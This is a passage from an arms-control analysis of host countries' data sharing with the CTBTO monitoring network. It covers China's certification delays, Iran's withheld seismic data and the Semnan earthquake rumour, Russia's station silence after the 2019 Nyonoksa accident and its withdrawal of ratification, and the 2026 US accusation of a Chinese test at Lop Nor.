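China may also have wanted better information about North Korea, which had tested a nuclear device in February 2013. In 2018, Chinese officials presented the stations as a way to track such tests, according to Asia Times. That would be a good reason to build the stations, but a less obvious reason to share their data with 180 other governments.

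### Certification since 2017

Almost eight years passed between the fifth certification, in December 2017, and the sixth. Robert Floyd, Zerbo's successor, pressed for the remaining certifications on a visit in November 2023. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *2024 National Data Center Workshop Opens in Beijing* (2024) records that he raised the subject again in October 2024, when China hosted nearly 100 experts from more than 60 countries. The Commission certified IS16 at Kunming in 2025, 12 years after Zerbo attended a ceremony to mark its installation.

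| Facility | Place | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| PS12 | Hailar | Primary seismic | Certified, November 2017 |
| PS13 | Lanzhou | Primary seismic | Certified, November 2017 |
| RN20 | Beijing | Radionuclide | Certified, December 2017 |
| RN21 | Lanzhou | Radionuclide | Certified, December 2016 |
| RN22 | Guangzhou | Radionuclide | Certified, September 2017 |
| IS16 | Kunming | Infrasound | Certified, 2025 |
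| AS20 | Baijiatuan | Auxiliary seismic | Installed |
| AS21 | Kunming | Auxiliary seismic | Installed |
| AS22 | Sheshan, Shanghai | Auxiliary seismic | Installed, certification work launched in October 2025 |
| AS23 | Xi'an | Auxiliary seismic | Installed, certification work launched in October 2025 |
| IS15 | Beijing | Infrasound | Under construction |
| RL6 | Beijing | Radionuclide laboratory | Planned |

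The statuses come from CTBTO's country profile. Frantz, Khan and Prasad's figure of 11 certified facilities may be a mistake, since 11 is the number of stations China is due to host.

In October 2025 Floyd attended a ceremony marking the start of certification work on AS22 and AS23. Global Times' *China safeguards intl nuclear disarmament and non-proliferation regime* (2025) reported that the foreign ministry used his praise to present China as a defender of the disarmament system. Neither station had been certified by October 2026, but the delay is not yet suspicious, because RN21 took almost three years to go from the start of China's data flow to certification.

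All four of the built but uncertified stations are auxiliary stations, which the host country pays to run. China can easily afford this, but it means that the operators don't get a contract to cover running costs once a station is certified, as operators of other types of station do. That may have made the auxiliary stations a lower priority.

Cooperation at the certified stations appears to be working. Maintenance teams visited RN21 and RN22 in 2025, according to the CTBTO. But China has still not concluded a facility agreement, and another dispute over contracts could interrupt the data again.

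## Iran: stations installed and their data withheld

Iran has built three of the five stations the treaty assigns it, but it appears to have sent data for only a short time. Its one certified station, near Tehran, started in December 2001 and stopped within two months. In 2018 the Iranian government said it was sending no data to Vienna, and there is no public sign that this has changed. When a rumour spread in October 2024 that Iran had tested a nuclear weapon, seismologists could show from recordings in other countries that the event was an earthquake, but such recordings might not have been enough to identify a smaller event.

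### Three stations built, one certified

The certified station, PS21, is a primary seismic station near the village of Charan, 45 kilometres north-west of Tehran. The International Institute of Earthquake Engineering and Seismology (IIEES), an Iranian research institute, built it under contract to the Secretariat, according to CTBTO's *Six more IMS stations certified*. PS21 has a single set of sensors rather than an array, which would measure the direction to an event more accurately (CTBTO, 2022).

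Iran has also installed two auxiliary seismic stations, AS46 at Kerman in the south-east and AS47 at Shushtar in the south-west, but neither is certified. The infrasound station IS29 and the radionuclide station RN36 were still only planned in May 2026, according to CTBTO's volume of fellowship papers.

### When the data stopped

The Commission probably certified PS21 around the end of 2001. CTBTO's notice is dated April 2008, but the latest event described in it is from November 2001. A station must be sending reliable data to be certified, so PS21 seems to have stopped sending data very soon after meeting that condition.

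On 11 April 2002 Wolfgang Hoffmann, then head of the CTBTO, told reporters that Iran had sent no data since January, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *CTBTO Marks Fifth Anniversary* (2002). "This worries us," he said. Iranian officials had told him that their parliament was asking whether Iran was legally required to send data, and that the government was working with parliament to settle the question.

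Iran's representative in Vienna, Pirouz Hosseini, called the information "erroneous" and said Iran had always supplied data. Disarmament Diplomacy dates his denial to 14 April 2002. The Irish Times' *Iran denies breach of ban on nuclear testing* reported both the denial and the CTBTO's account that the station began working in December 2001 and stopped transmitting at the end of January.

Hosseini's claim is hard to accept, because the CTBTO could see which data were reaching Vienna, and Iranian officials had explained why the data had stopped. He also denied that Iran had decided to stop sending data. He may have meant only that nobody had formally decided while parliament considered the question.

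It is unclear whether PS21 resumed after that. In December 2009 a CTBTO spokeswoman, Annika Thunborg, said that several sensors were already inside Iran, but RFE/RL did not quote her on whether they were sending data. The clearest later evidence is from 2018, when Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Bahram Qasemi, said that the CTBTO had no "active center or monitoring equipment" in Iran and that no information was going to its headquarters, according to the Iranian newspaper Financial Tribune.

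If Qasemi meant his statement about the equipment literally, it was wrong, because Iran has one certified station and two installed ones. His statement about the data is easier to believe, but he had a reason to play down any cooperation because he was responding to a news report that presented the stations as a way for Washington to watch Iran.

PS21 is probably still not sending data in 2026, but the evidence is indirect. Its certification shows only that it once met the specifications. The certified primary stations delivered about 88% of their expected data in 2024, which is low enough that five of them could have sent nothing all year. The CTBTO publicised the first data from China in 2014 and would probably have done the same if Iran had resumed sending data. Iran did not mention its own stations in its statements to the Commission in March, June and August 2026.

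### Iran's reasons

Iran says it strongly supports the treaty and wants it to enter into force soon, but objects to the Secretariat acting as though the treaty were already in force. Parliament's question in 2002 was fair, since a signatory without a facility agreement probably has no duty to send data yet. Iranian diplomats have since turned the same point into a broader principle.

In June 2026, Iran's representative told the Commission that the Secretariat "must not act in a manner that implies or anticipates the implementation" of the treaty (Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna, *Iran Statment before 66th CTBTO PrepCom*, 2026). The delegation repeated the point in August, saying that the Secretariat "should not function as though the Treaty has already entered into force" (Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna, *Iran Statement at 67th Working Group B of the CTBTO*, 2026).

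In June the representative also explained that this mattered to Iran because some nuclear powers may have less incentive to ratify the treaty if it is already being carried out in practice. Aust and colleagues attributed a similar concern to China, that uncommitted states would benefit from the network. The argument is awkward for Iran, which is itself one of the nine states whose ratification is missing. Seeing the network work could also make governments more willing to ratify if they had doubted that cheating could be detected.

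Iran has applied the principle to other parts of the network for years. In *Statement of Iran before The Plenary Meeting of the 56th Session*, Ghaebi (2021), then Iran's deputy representative, called on the Secretariat to suspend its mobile noble gas systems until the signatories agreed on their use, because the treaty fixes the number and location of radionuclide stations. Ghaebi also warned that using IMS data for purposes other than the test ban might create new obligations. Scientists use mobile systems to measure the radioactive xenon that reactors and medical isotope plants normally release, so they can recognise xenon from a nuclear test. In March 2026 the delegation again urged the Secretariat not to start such projects without agreed guidance (Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna, *Iran Statement at 66th Working Group B of CTBTO*, 2026).

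This principle seems to partly explain why PS21 sends no data, because the question in parliament concerned the same issue. But the principle does not require a host to withhold data, since China, Israel and the United States send theirs without having ratified the treaty. Iran also asked in August for broader access to verification data and expertise, although it probably sends no station data itself.

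Iran's suspicion of spying became public in December 2009, after the CTBTO announced the completion of PS44, a primary seismic station near Ashgabat in Turkmenistan. The station is a few kilometres from the Iranian border and had been sending data since October 2008, according to the Arms Control Association's *CTBT Monitoring Station Completed Near Iran*. RFE/RL reported that Abolfazl Zohrehvand, a senior Iranian diplomat, called the CTBT "an espionage treaty" and predicted that more stations would follow around Iran. He also suggested that Iran had halted plans to build stations on its own territory.

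Thunborg replied that negotiators had chosen the sites in the mid-1990s and Iran had taken part in those talks. This is a good answer to the charge that the station was aimed at Iran. It does not remove the more general worry that a seismometer near Tehran could record accidents or explosions at military sites, and that more than 180 governments, including Israel and the United States, could receive the recordings. But withholding PS21's data mainly conceals small explosions, because stations in neighbouring countries would record large ones anyway.

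The 2018 dispute concerned communications equipment. Al-Monitor, a news site covering the Middle East, had reported that the US deputy secretary of state, John Sullivan, had signed a waiver allowing Hughes Network Systems, an American company, to export satellite dishes and other equipment that the CTBTO had requested for its stations in Iran. Al-Monitor described the stations as a live channel through which American policymakers could watch Iran's nuclear activity. Qasemi called the report incorrect and skewed, and said the CTBTO was not active in Iran because Iran had not ratified the treaty.

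The report must have strengthened Iranian suspicions, but it also suggests a more ordinary cause of delay. American export controls may have held up the link to Vienna even when Iran was willing to connect its stations. The controls do not explain why the data stopped in 2002, when officials on both sides were discussing a legal question.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2025 and again on 28 February 2026. The second war lasted about six weeks, until a ceasefire on 8 April, according to Abdulla's *UN nuclear watchdog admits it can’t catch every nuclear test*. Iran condemned the attacks at the Commission's meetings and said the targets included nuclear facilities, hospitals and schools. It did not mention damage to monitoring stations or say that the attacks had affected its policy on data, which long predates them.

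### The rumour of October 2024

On 5 October 2024 an earthquake struck Semnan province, roughly 100 kilometres from Tehran. Iran had fired missiles at Israel four days earlier, and people were already speculating that Israel would strike Iranian nuclear sites in return (Kuramitsu, 2024, *Experts Dismiss Speculation Over Iran Nuclear Testing*). Many social media users concluded that Iran had tested a nuclear weapon.

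*The propagation of seismic waves, misinformation, and disinformation* (Fernando, Maguire and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed how the rumour spread. The earthquake happened at 19:15 UTC. At 19:32 someone suggested on Twitter/X that it was an Israeli strike, and the first claim of a nuclear test that the researchers found came six minutes later. Within a day, users were sharing a seismogram from a station in Armenia as proof. The recording was genuine, but it showed a different, local event from about seven hours earlier. Many posts credited the analysis to unnamed "Armenian scientists", whom the researchers could not trace. An account linked to pro-Russian disinformation published one of the most widely shared versions.

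A false alarm in Israel made things worse. The European-Mediterranean Seismological Centre (EMSC) uses sudden increases in online searches and posts to detect earthquakes quickly. At 19:36 it automatically reported one near Tel Aviv, probably because Israelis who had heard the news from Iran were searching for information. The alert received more than 140,000 views, but the correction 15 minutes later received fewer than 20,000. Some users took the reports from Iran and Israel as evidence that the two countries had attacked each other.

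The CTBTO rejected the rumour on 7 October, according to Kuramitsu, although the notice on its website is dated 9 October. Its post had fewer than 5,000 views, while the most widespread false post had more than 30,000. News outlets in India, Britain and several other countries repeated the speculation. Persian-language media were mostly accurate, relying on Iranian seismologists and official data.

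### How seismologists recognised an earthquake

The CTBTO's analysts used data from more than 25 IMS stations and measured a body-wave magnitude of 4.2 (CTBTO, 2024). They found the event consistent with earlier earthquakes in the area, including one of magnitude 4.2 in August 2015 and one of magnitude 4.1 in January 2018. The notice also covers a magnitude 4.0 earthquake from that morning and places both events in northern Semnan, but the coordinates it gives for them are about 500 kilometres apart.

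The event was slightly larger in magnitude than North Korea's first nuclear test, so its detection was never in doubt. Under conditions like Iran's, a magnitude of 4.2 corresponds to an explosion of about 1.5 kilotons, according to the National Research Council's formula.

In a separate check on what caused the earthquake, Fernando and colleagues used surface waves from 22 stations around the world to calculate its moment tensor, a set of numbers that describes the pattern of forces at the source. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, while a slipping fault pushes in some directions and pulls in others. The result matched a reverse fault, in which compression pushes one block of rock up over another. Such faults are common in Iran, where the Arabian and Eurasian plates are converging.

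The standard version of this method assumes that the source did not change in volume, so it cannot directly measure how explosive an event was. The result is still strong evidence against a test, because the largest number in the solution, more than twice the size of any other, describes a shearing motion that a simple explosion would not produce.

The ratio of P-waves to S-waves was less clear. Explosions usually have high ratios, and the median here was 1.17, high for a natural event but within the range of known earthquakes. Three other events in the area also had variable and sometimes high ratios, so Fernando and colleagues attributed the result to the region rather than to anything unusual about this earthquake. An analyst who had only the ratio would have found it harder to dismiss the rumour.

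The US Geological Survey published a depth of 10 kilometres and Fernando and colleagues used 12, but both are default values that seismologists enter when the data cannot determine the depth. Some people argued that 10 kilometres was too shallow for an earthquake, and others argued that it proved Iran had a very sophisticated weapons programme. Fernando and colleagues suggest labelling such depths "unconstrained".

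In the CTBTO's fellowship volume, Jafar Yaghoubi and Abdulla Alkaabi list depth among the factors that distinguished the event from a test, and write that the network "conclusively identified" earthquakes. The CTBTO itself said, more carefully, that the events were "consistent with previous earthquakes". Even without the depth, the moment tensor and the similarity to earlier earthquakes make a convincing case that the event was an earthquake.

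### What data from Iran would have added

Fernando and colleagues had no recordings from within about 550 kilometres of the earthquake, and nearly all the stations in the region were to its north-east. Of the three Iranian stations, PS21 is about 150 to 180 kilometres north-west of the earthquake, Shushtar about 500 kilometres south-west, and Kerman about 700 kilometres south-east. Together with stations such as PS44 to the north-east, they would have surrounded it.

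The withheld data would probably have improved the estimate of the event's location. The CTBTO's estimate and the US Geological Survey's are about 29 kilometres apart. An on-site inspection covers a radius of 18 kilometres, so inspectors who centred their search on one estimate would not have reached the other.

The National Research Council similarly advised against relying on stations that lie in a narrow range of directions from an event. It drew this lesson from a seismic event of about magnitude 3.5 near Russia's Arctic test site in August 1997. Early estimates of its location were poor, and an American newspaper reported that it had explosive characteristics. Data from stations in Norway, Finland and Spitsbergen then showed that it had occurred under the Kara Sea, well away from the test site, and later work confirmed that it was an earthquake.

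Iran's own catalogue gives an idea of what nearby stations can do. In October 2013 IIEES (2013) used five stations to locate a magnitude 3.3 earthquake less than four kilometres from the CTBTO's position for the 2024 event, and estimated its depth at 16 kilometres, far too deep for a nuclear test. That estimate is uncertain because it used only five stations, but the international catalogues had only default depths for the much larger 2024 event. PS21 alone would probably not have settled the depth, which usually requires a station much closer to the epicentre.

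Foreign governments might also distrust a catalogue published by the country under suspicion. Digitally signed recordings from IMS stations would be more convincing, so by withholding them Iran gave up evidence it could have used in its own defence.

Nearby stations matter more as events get smaller. The January 2018 earthquake was only 0.1 magnitude units smaller than the 2024 earthquake, but its signals were too weak relative to the noise for Fernando and colleagues to get a stable moment tensor. For explosions of about a kiloton or less, analysts would therefore often have to rely on other evidence, such as the P-to-S ratio, which is hard to interpret in this region.

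Yaghoubi and Alkaabi put the detection threshold around Semnan at about magnitude 3.25, which in Iranian conditions corresponds to roughly 160 tonnes. According to Abdulla, the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, gave a more cautious figure for the world as a whole in April 2026, saying the network would detect any explosion of at least 500 tonnes but that confidence was much lower below that. The table combines these estimates with the National Research Council's for stations at regional distances, and gives approximate yields for explosions that nobody has tried to muffle.

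| Magnitude | Equivalent explosion in Iran | What stations outside Iran can probably do | What Iran's seismic stations would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 1.5 kilotons | Detect and identify it | A better location and a quicker, firmer identification |
| 3.25 to 4.1 | 160 tonnes to 1.1 kilotons | Detect it, but not always identify it | Mainly identification |
| 2.8 to 3.25 | 55 to 160 tonnes | Detect it some of the time | Detection as well as identification |
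| Below 2.8 | Under 55 tonnes | Usually miss it | Occasional recordings, mostly of events close to a station |

Public earthquake catalogues also suggest that foreign coverage thins below about magnitude 4. German, Russian, Ukrainian, American and Azerbaijani agencies supplied data on a magnitude 4.3 earthquake near Semnan in March 2024 (EMSC, 2024). EMSC lists only the University of Tehran as a source for a magnitude 3.9 earthquake there in April 2025 (EMSC, 2025) and a magnitude 3.2 earthquake five days later. The IMS may have recorded both of these smaller earthquakes, since agencies do not report everything they detect, but the catalogue has no foreign data to compare with the Iranian figures.

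Decoupling could make a larger explosion look this small. The National Research Council estimates that decoupling in hard rock weakens the signal by a factor of 20 to 40, so a decoupled one-kiloton test in Iran would have a magnitude of only about 2.4 to 2.7.

PS21 could not close this gap alone, because the network normally needs detections at three stations. Its contribution would be smaller than the loss NORSAR estimated for southwest Asia in 2001, when neither PS21 nor PS44 was working. As auxiliary stations, Kerman and Shushtar would help more with identification than with detection.

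RN36, the unbuilt radionuclide station, could have added evidence from air samples. If it had been downwind of the earthquake, clean samples would have counted against a nuclear test without ruling one out.

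## Russia: stations that went silent in 2019 and kept running after 2023

Russia hosts 32 of the network's 337 facilities and normally sends their data to Vienna. But in August 2019, five of its seven working radionuclide stations stopped sending data within five days of an accident with a nuclear-powered missile. Russia had ratified the treaty nineteen years earlier. It withdrew that ratification in November 2023, yet its stations appear to have kept running. Ratification therefore did not reliably predict whether Russia would send data. The content of the August 2019 data explains more, because it could have revealed details of a secret weapon.

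### The explosion at Nyonoksa

At about nine in the morning on 8 August 2019, an explosion occurred at Nyonoksa, a Russian weapons test site on the White Sea. One seismic and three infrasound IMS stations recorded it, according to the University of Vienna's *The nuclear accident of 8 August 2019 in Nyonoksa near Severodvinsk (Russia)*. In Severodvinsk, a city 25 kilometres to the east, the radiation dose rate rose briefly from about 0.11 to 2 microsieverts an hour and returned to normal by two in the afternoon.

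The table follows the events day by day, mainly from a timeline by Krzyzaniak (2019).

| Date (2019) | Radionuclide stations | Statements and findings |
|---|---|---|
| 8 August | All seven working | The Defence Ministry reports a fire during a test of a liquid-fuelled engine and says radiation is normal. Severodvinsk reports a brief rise, then deletes the notice. |
| 10 August | Dubna and Kirov stop | Rosatom, the state nuclear company, says five of its employees died in a test involving "isotopic sources of fuel". Station managers tell the CTBTO they have technical problems. |
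| 13 August | Bilibino, Peleduy and Zalesovo stop | Roshydromet, the state weather agency, confirms a brief jump in radiation on 8 August. |
| 20 August | Peleduy and Bilibino are back and sending stored data | Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov says that sharing the data is voluntary. |
| 26 August | No announcement | Roshydromet names four radioactive isotopes released by the explosion. |
| 29 August | No announcement | News of an American intelligence report says the accident happened while a crew was recovering a missile from the seabed. |
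| 10 October | No announcement | The US State Department says publicly that a nuclear reaction caused the explosion during the recovery. |

Many early reports counted four silent stations, the ones the CTBTO had named: Dubna, Kirov, Bilibino and Zalesovo. Peleduy's outage became widely known only when the CTBTO's head, Lassina Zerbo, announced that the station had resumed. An eighth station, at Norilsk, was still under construction, according to Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019). The CTBTO does not appear to have announced when Dubna, Kirov and Zalesovo resumed.

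### Was the silence deliberate?

Russian officials told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues". The outages are very unlikely to have been a coincidence. Pollack (2019), in *Guest Post*, reported that Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, a scientist at an American research centre, had calculated that five stations were extraordinarily unlikely to go silent independently within days of each other. A rough estimate supports this: if each station were independently down 4.5% of the time, the network's average for particle stations in 2024, at least five of seven would be down together about once in 290,000 checks.

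That calculation assumes the stations failed independently, so it does not rule out a shared cause. A fault in a common link to Vienna could silence several stations at once, which is roughly what the Russian officials described. But a single fault would not easily explain why the stations went silent in two groups three days apart.

The order in which the stations stopped sending data is more suspicious. Zerbo published a computer simulation of how the wind would have carried radioactive material from the site. The table compares the arrival times that the University of Vienna read off the simulation with the dates the stations stopped.

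| Station | Stopped sending | Plume due in the simulation | Sending again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubna | 10 August | 10 August, 12:00 UTC | Not announced |
| Kirov | 10 August | 11 August, 12:00 UTC | Not announced |
| Zalesovo | 13 August | 13 August, 18:00 UTC | Not announced |
| Bilibino | 13 August | Possibly 15 to 18 August, but outside the map | By 20 August |
| Peleduy | 13 August | No time given | By 20 August |

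Dubna, Kirov and Zalesovo all stopped sending data on the day the plume was due or the day before. They were the three stations still silent when Peleduy and Bilibino came back. According to *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* (Bushuev and Lasica, 2019), the two stations that never stopped were in the far east of the country, where the arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis saw no chance that they would record anything unusual.

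Bilibino and Peleduy fit the pattern less well, since the simulation does not clearly place either in the plume. Someone trying to hide the release might have stopped their transmissions as a precaution and restored them once the risk seemed to have passed. Their stored data show that they kept measuring while they were silent, which fits a broken link as well as an order to stop transmitting.

Zerbo publicly thanked the Russian station operators for "excellent cooperation" when the two stations resumed. He depended on the same operators to restore the other three, so his praise is weak evidence that the fault was technical. No published document proves that anyone ordered the shutdown, but a deliberate decision is by far the most likely explanation.

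### What the data could have shown

The main open question after the accident was whether the missile carried a reactor. Rosatom's wording suggested a radioisotope generator, which makes electricity from the heat of radioactive decay without a chain reaction. The University of Vienna's first analysis favoured a source of this kind, partly because it would be easier to build than a miniature reactor.

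Roshydromet's list of isotopes changed that assessment. The isotopes were strontium-91, barium-139, barium-140 and lanthanum-140, all products of nuclear fission. Barium-139 has a half-life of about 83 minutes, so any in the air of Severodvinsk that day must have formed only hours earlier. The chain reaction was therefore probably running during the accident or shortly before it, which agrees with the State Department's later account.

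Pollack points out that the four isotopes confirm fission but reveal little else. Michael Schöppner, a scientist in Vienna who worked closely with the CTBTO, told Bushuev and Lasica that an expert could tell what kind of nuclear accident had happened from the proportions of different isotopes. Those proportions could also have helped to show that the source was a reactor and not a small nuclear explosion, so the missing data might have supported Russia's position under the treaty.

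Dubna would have received only part of this evidence, because the plume took about 54 hours to get there. By then the barium-139 would have decayed away and only about 2% of the strontium-91 would have been left. Almost nine-tenths of the barium-140 would have remained, along with any longer-lived isotopes, and the station could have measured these if enough had reached it.

Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, quoted by the University of Vienna, thought Russia probably wanted to hide the technical details of the missile's propulsion system. Pollack suggested that Russia also wanted to avoid embarrassment and alarm at home. It seems less likely that Russia was hiding a serious danger to the public, because Schöppner judged the highest dose rate reported in Severodvinsk to be lower than that on a transatlantic flight. Conditions closer to the explosion may have been much worse.

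Roshydromet published four of the isotopes, which is odd if Russia wanted to hide them. One explanation is that different bodies controlled the isotope list and the station data. Roshydromet is a civilian agency, whereas the Defence Ministry ran both the monitoring stations and the missile test, according to Meduza, so the ministry with the secret to protect also controlled the station data. Roshydromet's short list may also have revealed too little about the reactor's design to worry the military.

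### What other countries could detect

Foreign air samples did little to replace the missing data, because the simulated plume stayed almost entirely over Russia. It would have reached its first IMS station abroad, Ulaanbaatar in Mongolia, on 18 August, ten days after the explosion.

Norway was much closer but mostly upwind. On 15 August its nuclear safety authority reported radioactive iodine at Svanhovd, near the Russian border. Norwegian stations detect such iodine six to eight times a year, and the authority could not say whether this sample was connected to the accident.

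The seismic evidence was ambiguous too. On 23 August NORSAR reported a second explosion about two hours after the first. Four days later it said the second signal might have come from mining in Finland.

Satellite images and shipping records were more useful. *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) reports that researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in California used both to find that a Rosatom ship that specialises in carrying nuclear cargo was near the site, and concluded that Russia was testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Russia calls the missile Burevestnik. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov appeared to confirm their conclusion on 21 August when he referred to a "nuclear-propelled missile".

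In October the State Department corrected one detail of the earlier American account, saying that the missile had been on the bed of the White Sea since a failed test in early 2018 and that the reaction occurred while Russia was recovering it. A year after the accident, Rofer (2020) was still cautious about this version, writing that the accident "seems to have occurred" as the reactor was being lifted.

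Other governments therefore learned roughly what had exploded, even without data from the Russian stations. The only isotope measurements they got were for the four isotopes that Roshydromet chose to publish. They might have learned more if the wind had blown towards Europe. After an unexplained release of ruthenium-106 in 2017, wind patterns suggested that the source was Mayak, a Russian nuclear plant, and a detailed study of the ruthenium in the samples confirmed it. According to Rofer, identifying the source still took two years.

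### Russia's defence of the silence

Ryabkov gave a different defence from the station managers'. He told the Russian news agency Interfax on 20 August that transmission was "strictly voluntary for any country", and that the CTBTO's mandate did not cover weapons development. If he was right, Russia was entitled to withhold the data whether or not its network had failed.

A CTBTO spokesperson agreed that sharing data was "not binding", partly because the treaty was not in force (Finnegan, *Russia says it doesn't have to share data on nuclear blast*, 2019). But Russia's facility agreement with the Commission was already in force.

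Ryabkov's point about the mandate has some merit. The treaty bans nuclear explosions, not tests of a reactor in a missile, and Zerbo had publicly circulated a simulation of an accident that was probably outside the ban. But other governments need the data to judge whether an event is relevant to the treaty. They have to take the host country's word if it may decide this alone and withhold the data.

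Russia made a similar argument about a treaty already in force, the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The convention requires its parties, including Russia, to tell the International Atomic Energy Agency about accidents whose radioactive releases could cross borders. According to Webb, when the agency asked, Russia's emergencies ministry replied that the convention did not apply because the facility was not for the peaceful use of nuclear energy. Russia thus disclosed little more under this convention than it did under the disputed duty to send station data.

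### The withdrawal of ratification

Russia signed the CTBT on the day it opened for signature and ratified it on 27 May 2000, according to TASS, the Russian state news agency. Revoking the ratification in 2023 took less than a month.

| Date (2023) | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 October | President Vladimir Putin calls on parliament to revoke the ratification |
| 17 October | The State Duma, the lower house, approves the bill unanimously on first reading |
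| 18 October | The Duma passes the bill |
| 25 October | The Federation Council, the upper house, approves it |
| 2 November | Putin signs the law, and Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov dates his letter to the United Nations |
| 3 November | The withdrawal takes effect at the United Nations |

Most of these dates come from European Pravda's *Putin signs law revoking Russia's ratification of Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2023). The date of the first reading comes from DW's *Russia's Duma votes to revoke nuclear test ban treaty* (2023), and the date of the final step comes from the United Nations' notice to governments, *Russian Federation* (2023).

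Russia said its aim was to match the United States, which has never ratified the treaty. Putin spoke of "mirroring" the American position, and the Duma's speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, called the step a "mirror response". Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy in Vienna, said it put the two countries on an equal footing.

On paper, Russia still has a firmer commitment on station data than the United States, because it has a facility agreement in force and the United States has none. The new law also removed only Article 1 of the Russian law of 2000, which contained the ratification, and kept the provisions on working with the monitoring system and the CTBTO, according to ICAN's *Russia revokes ratification of nuclear test ban treaty CTBT*.

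At the same time, the foreign ministry said Russia would remain a signatory, keep taking part in the Preparatory Commission and uphold its moratorium on testing, China Daily reported. Russia also said it intended to keep operating its IMS stations (Kuramitsu, 2024, *Russia Completes Last IMS Station*).

### Has Russia kept its stations running?

The first evidence came on 14 December 2023, six weeks after the withdrawal, when the CTBTO announced that AS92, an auxiliary seismic station at Yuzhno-Sakhalinsk on the Pacific coast, had been certified and was sending data. It was the last of Russia's 32 facilities to be finished. The project took 13 years, according to the CTBTO's *Russia's last global monitoring system station is installed, sending data*. A dispute over a permit to clear trees held up construction from September 2021 to May 2023, and the builders later had to stop again to transplant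 a protected plant species.

AS92 is only modest evidence that Russia kept its promise, because its installation was finished in August 2023, before Putin proposed the withdrawal. But Russia could still have refused to connect the station or delayed its certification, as other hosts have done, and it did neither. The radionuclide station at Norilsk, which was under construction during the 2019 accident, is also among the 32 certified facilities, so Russia completed it after the other stations went silent that year.

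Work that began or continued after the withdrawal is better evidence. According to CTBTO, in 2025 the Commission was renewing equipment at the primary seismic station PS34 at Norilsk and at the radionuclide stations at Peleduy and Bilibino, both of which had gone silent in 2019. The Commission also made an urgent purchase for the Norilsk radionuclide station, RN55, which was out of action or close to it. The trouble at RN55 looks like an ordinary technical problem, since the Commission would have had little reason to buy parts for a station whose host refused to run it.

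Training also continued. In the second quarter of 2025, operators of Russian seismic and other wave-detecting stations took a CTBTO course in Dubna. The next course there, from 20 to 24 April 2026, was for operators of radionuclide stations. The CTBTO organised it with the Special Monitoring Service of the Russian Defence Ministry, according to CTBTO's *Technical Training for Russian-Speaking Station Operators of Radionuclide Monitoring Stations*. This service, which is responsible for the stations and also helped build AS92, was therefore still working with the CTBTO more than two years after the withdrawal.

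None of this directly measures how much data Russia sends. The CTBTO publishes averages for each type of station but no figures for individual countries. Those averages still limit how many Russian stations could have been silent. In 2024 the 73 certified particle stations together lost as much data as about 3.3 stations would send in a year, so at most three of Russia's eight could have sent nothing all year. The infrasound stations lost the equivalent of 1.3 stations, so at most one in the world could have been silent all year. The auxiliary seismic stations lost the equivalent of 17, so their average alone could not rule out a long shutdown of the Russian ones.

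Annual averages would also hide a short silence like the one in 2019. If five stations stopped for ten days, the yearly average for 73 stations would fall by less than 0.2 percentage points. A government could withhold data at the most sensitive moment and still have an excellent record for the year.

There is no public sign of a dispute over Russian station data in 2026. In November the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, confirmed that Russian experts were taking part in a large inspection exercise in Namibia (Kommersant interview, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, 2026). The public disagreement is about testing. According to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), Russian officials blame the United States for the treaty not being in force, and the current American administration's approach has put the voluntary moratorium in doubt.

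### Why ratification was a poor guide

Russia withheld data in 2019 although it had ratified the treaty, and it kept sending data after withdrawing its ratification in 2023. Predicting data flow from ratification alone would have given the wrong answer both times.

Legal commitments may still matter. Ratification had created no duty to send data, so withdrawing it removed none. The facility agreement did concern data, and Russia has not announced its end. Since the agreement regulates the Commission's work on the stations, it may have helped to keep them running after 2023, although it did not keep them sending data in 2019.

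The two episodes differed mainly in what the data would have revealed. In an ordinary week, a Russian radionuclide station sends measurements of little military interest. In return, Russia receives data from the rest of the world, and the CTBTO pays to run the station. Withdrawing ratification changed none of this, and shutting the stations down would have undermined Russia's claim that it was only matching the United States, which runs its own stations. But in August 2019, the same stations could have recorded traces of a secret reactor, and the ministry testing the weapon could stop the transmissions.

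A host's normal record is therefore a poor guide to what it will do in a crisis. It helps more to know who controls the station, whether the host is doing anything nearby that the sensors could detect, and whether other countries could get the same information elsewhere. Seismic waves from a large explosion reach stations abroad, so withholding seismic data would hide less. The host has much more to gain by withholding data on a radioactive plume that stays over its own territory.

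Two episodes in one country support only a cautious conclusion, but Russia may soon provide another case. In August 2026, *Russia readies for Burevestnik test season* (Nilsen, 2026) reported that aircraft and ships were in place around Novaya Zemlya, in the Russian Arctic, apparently to monitor launches of the same type of missile. Observers believe the missile leaves a radioactive trail in flight. If a launch fails and the wind blows inland, the Russian stations downwind will again be able to record evidence that the Defence Ministry would prefer to hide.

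## The disputed 2020 event near Lop Nor

In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test near Lop Nor on 22 June 2020. The main public evidence is a seismic signal recorded at one station in Kazakhstan, and the signal is too weak to show whether the source was a nuclear explosion, a chemical explosion or an earthquake. The stations missing from the network probably made little difference, because the event was far smaller than anything the network can reliably identify. The treaty not being in force mattered more, because it meant that no government could request an inspection.

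### The accusation and its setting

Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, made the accusation in a speech in Geneva on 6 February 2026. In the speech, reprinted in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026), he named one test, on 22 June 2020, and accused the Chinese military of using decoupling to hide it. According to Liang's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026), this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory.

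DiNanno also said that China had prepared for tests with yields "in the hundreds of tons". He did not say that the 2020 test was that large, although some reports, including *Beijing refutes US nuclear test accusations* (Zhou, 2026), combined the two claims.

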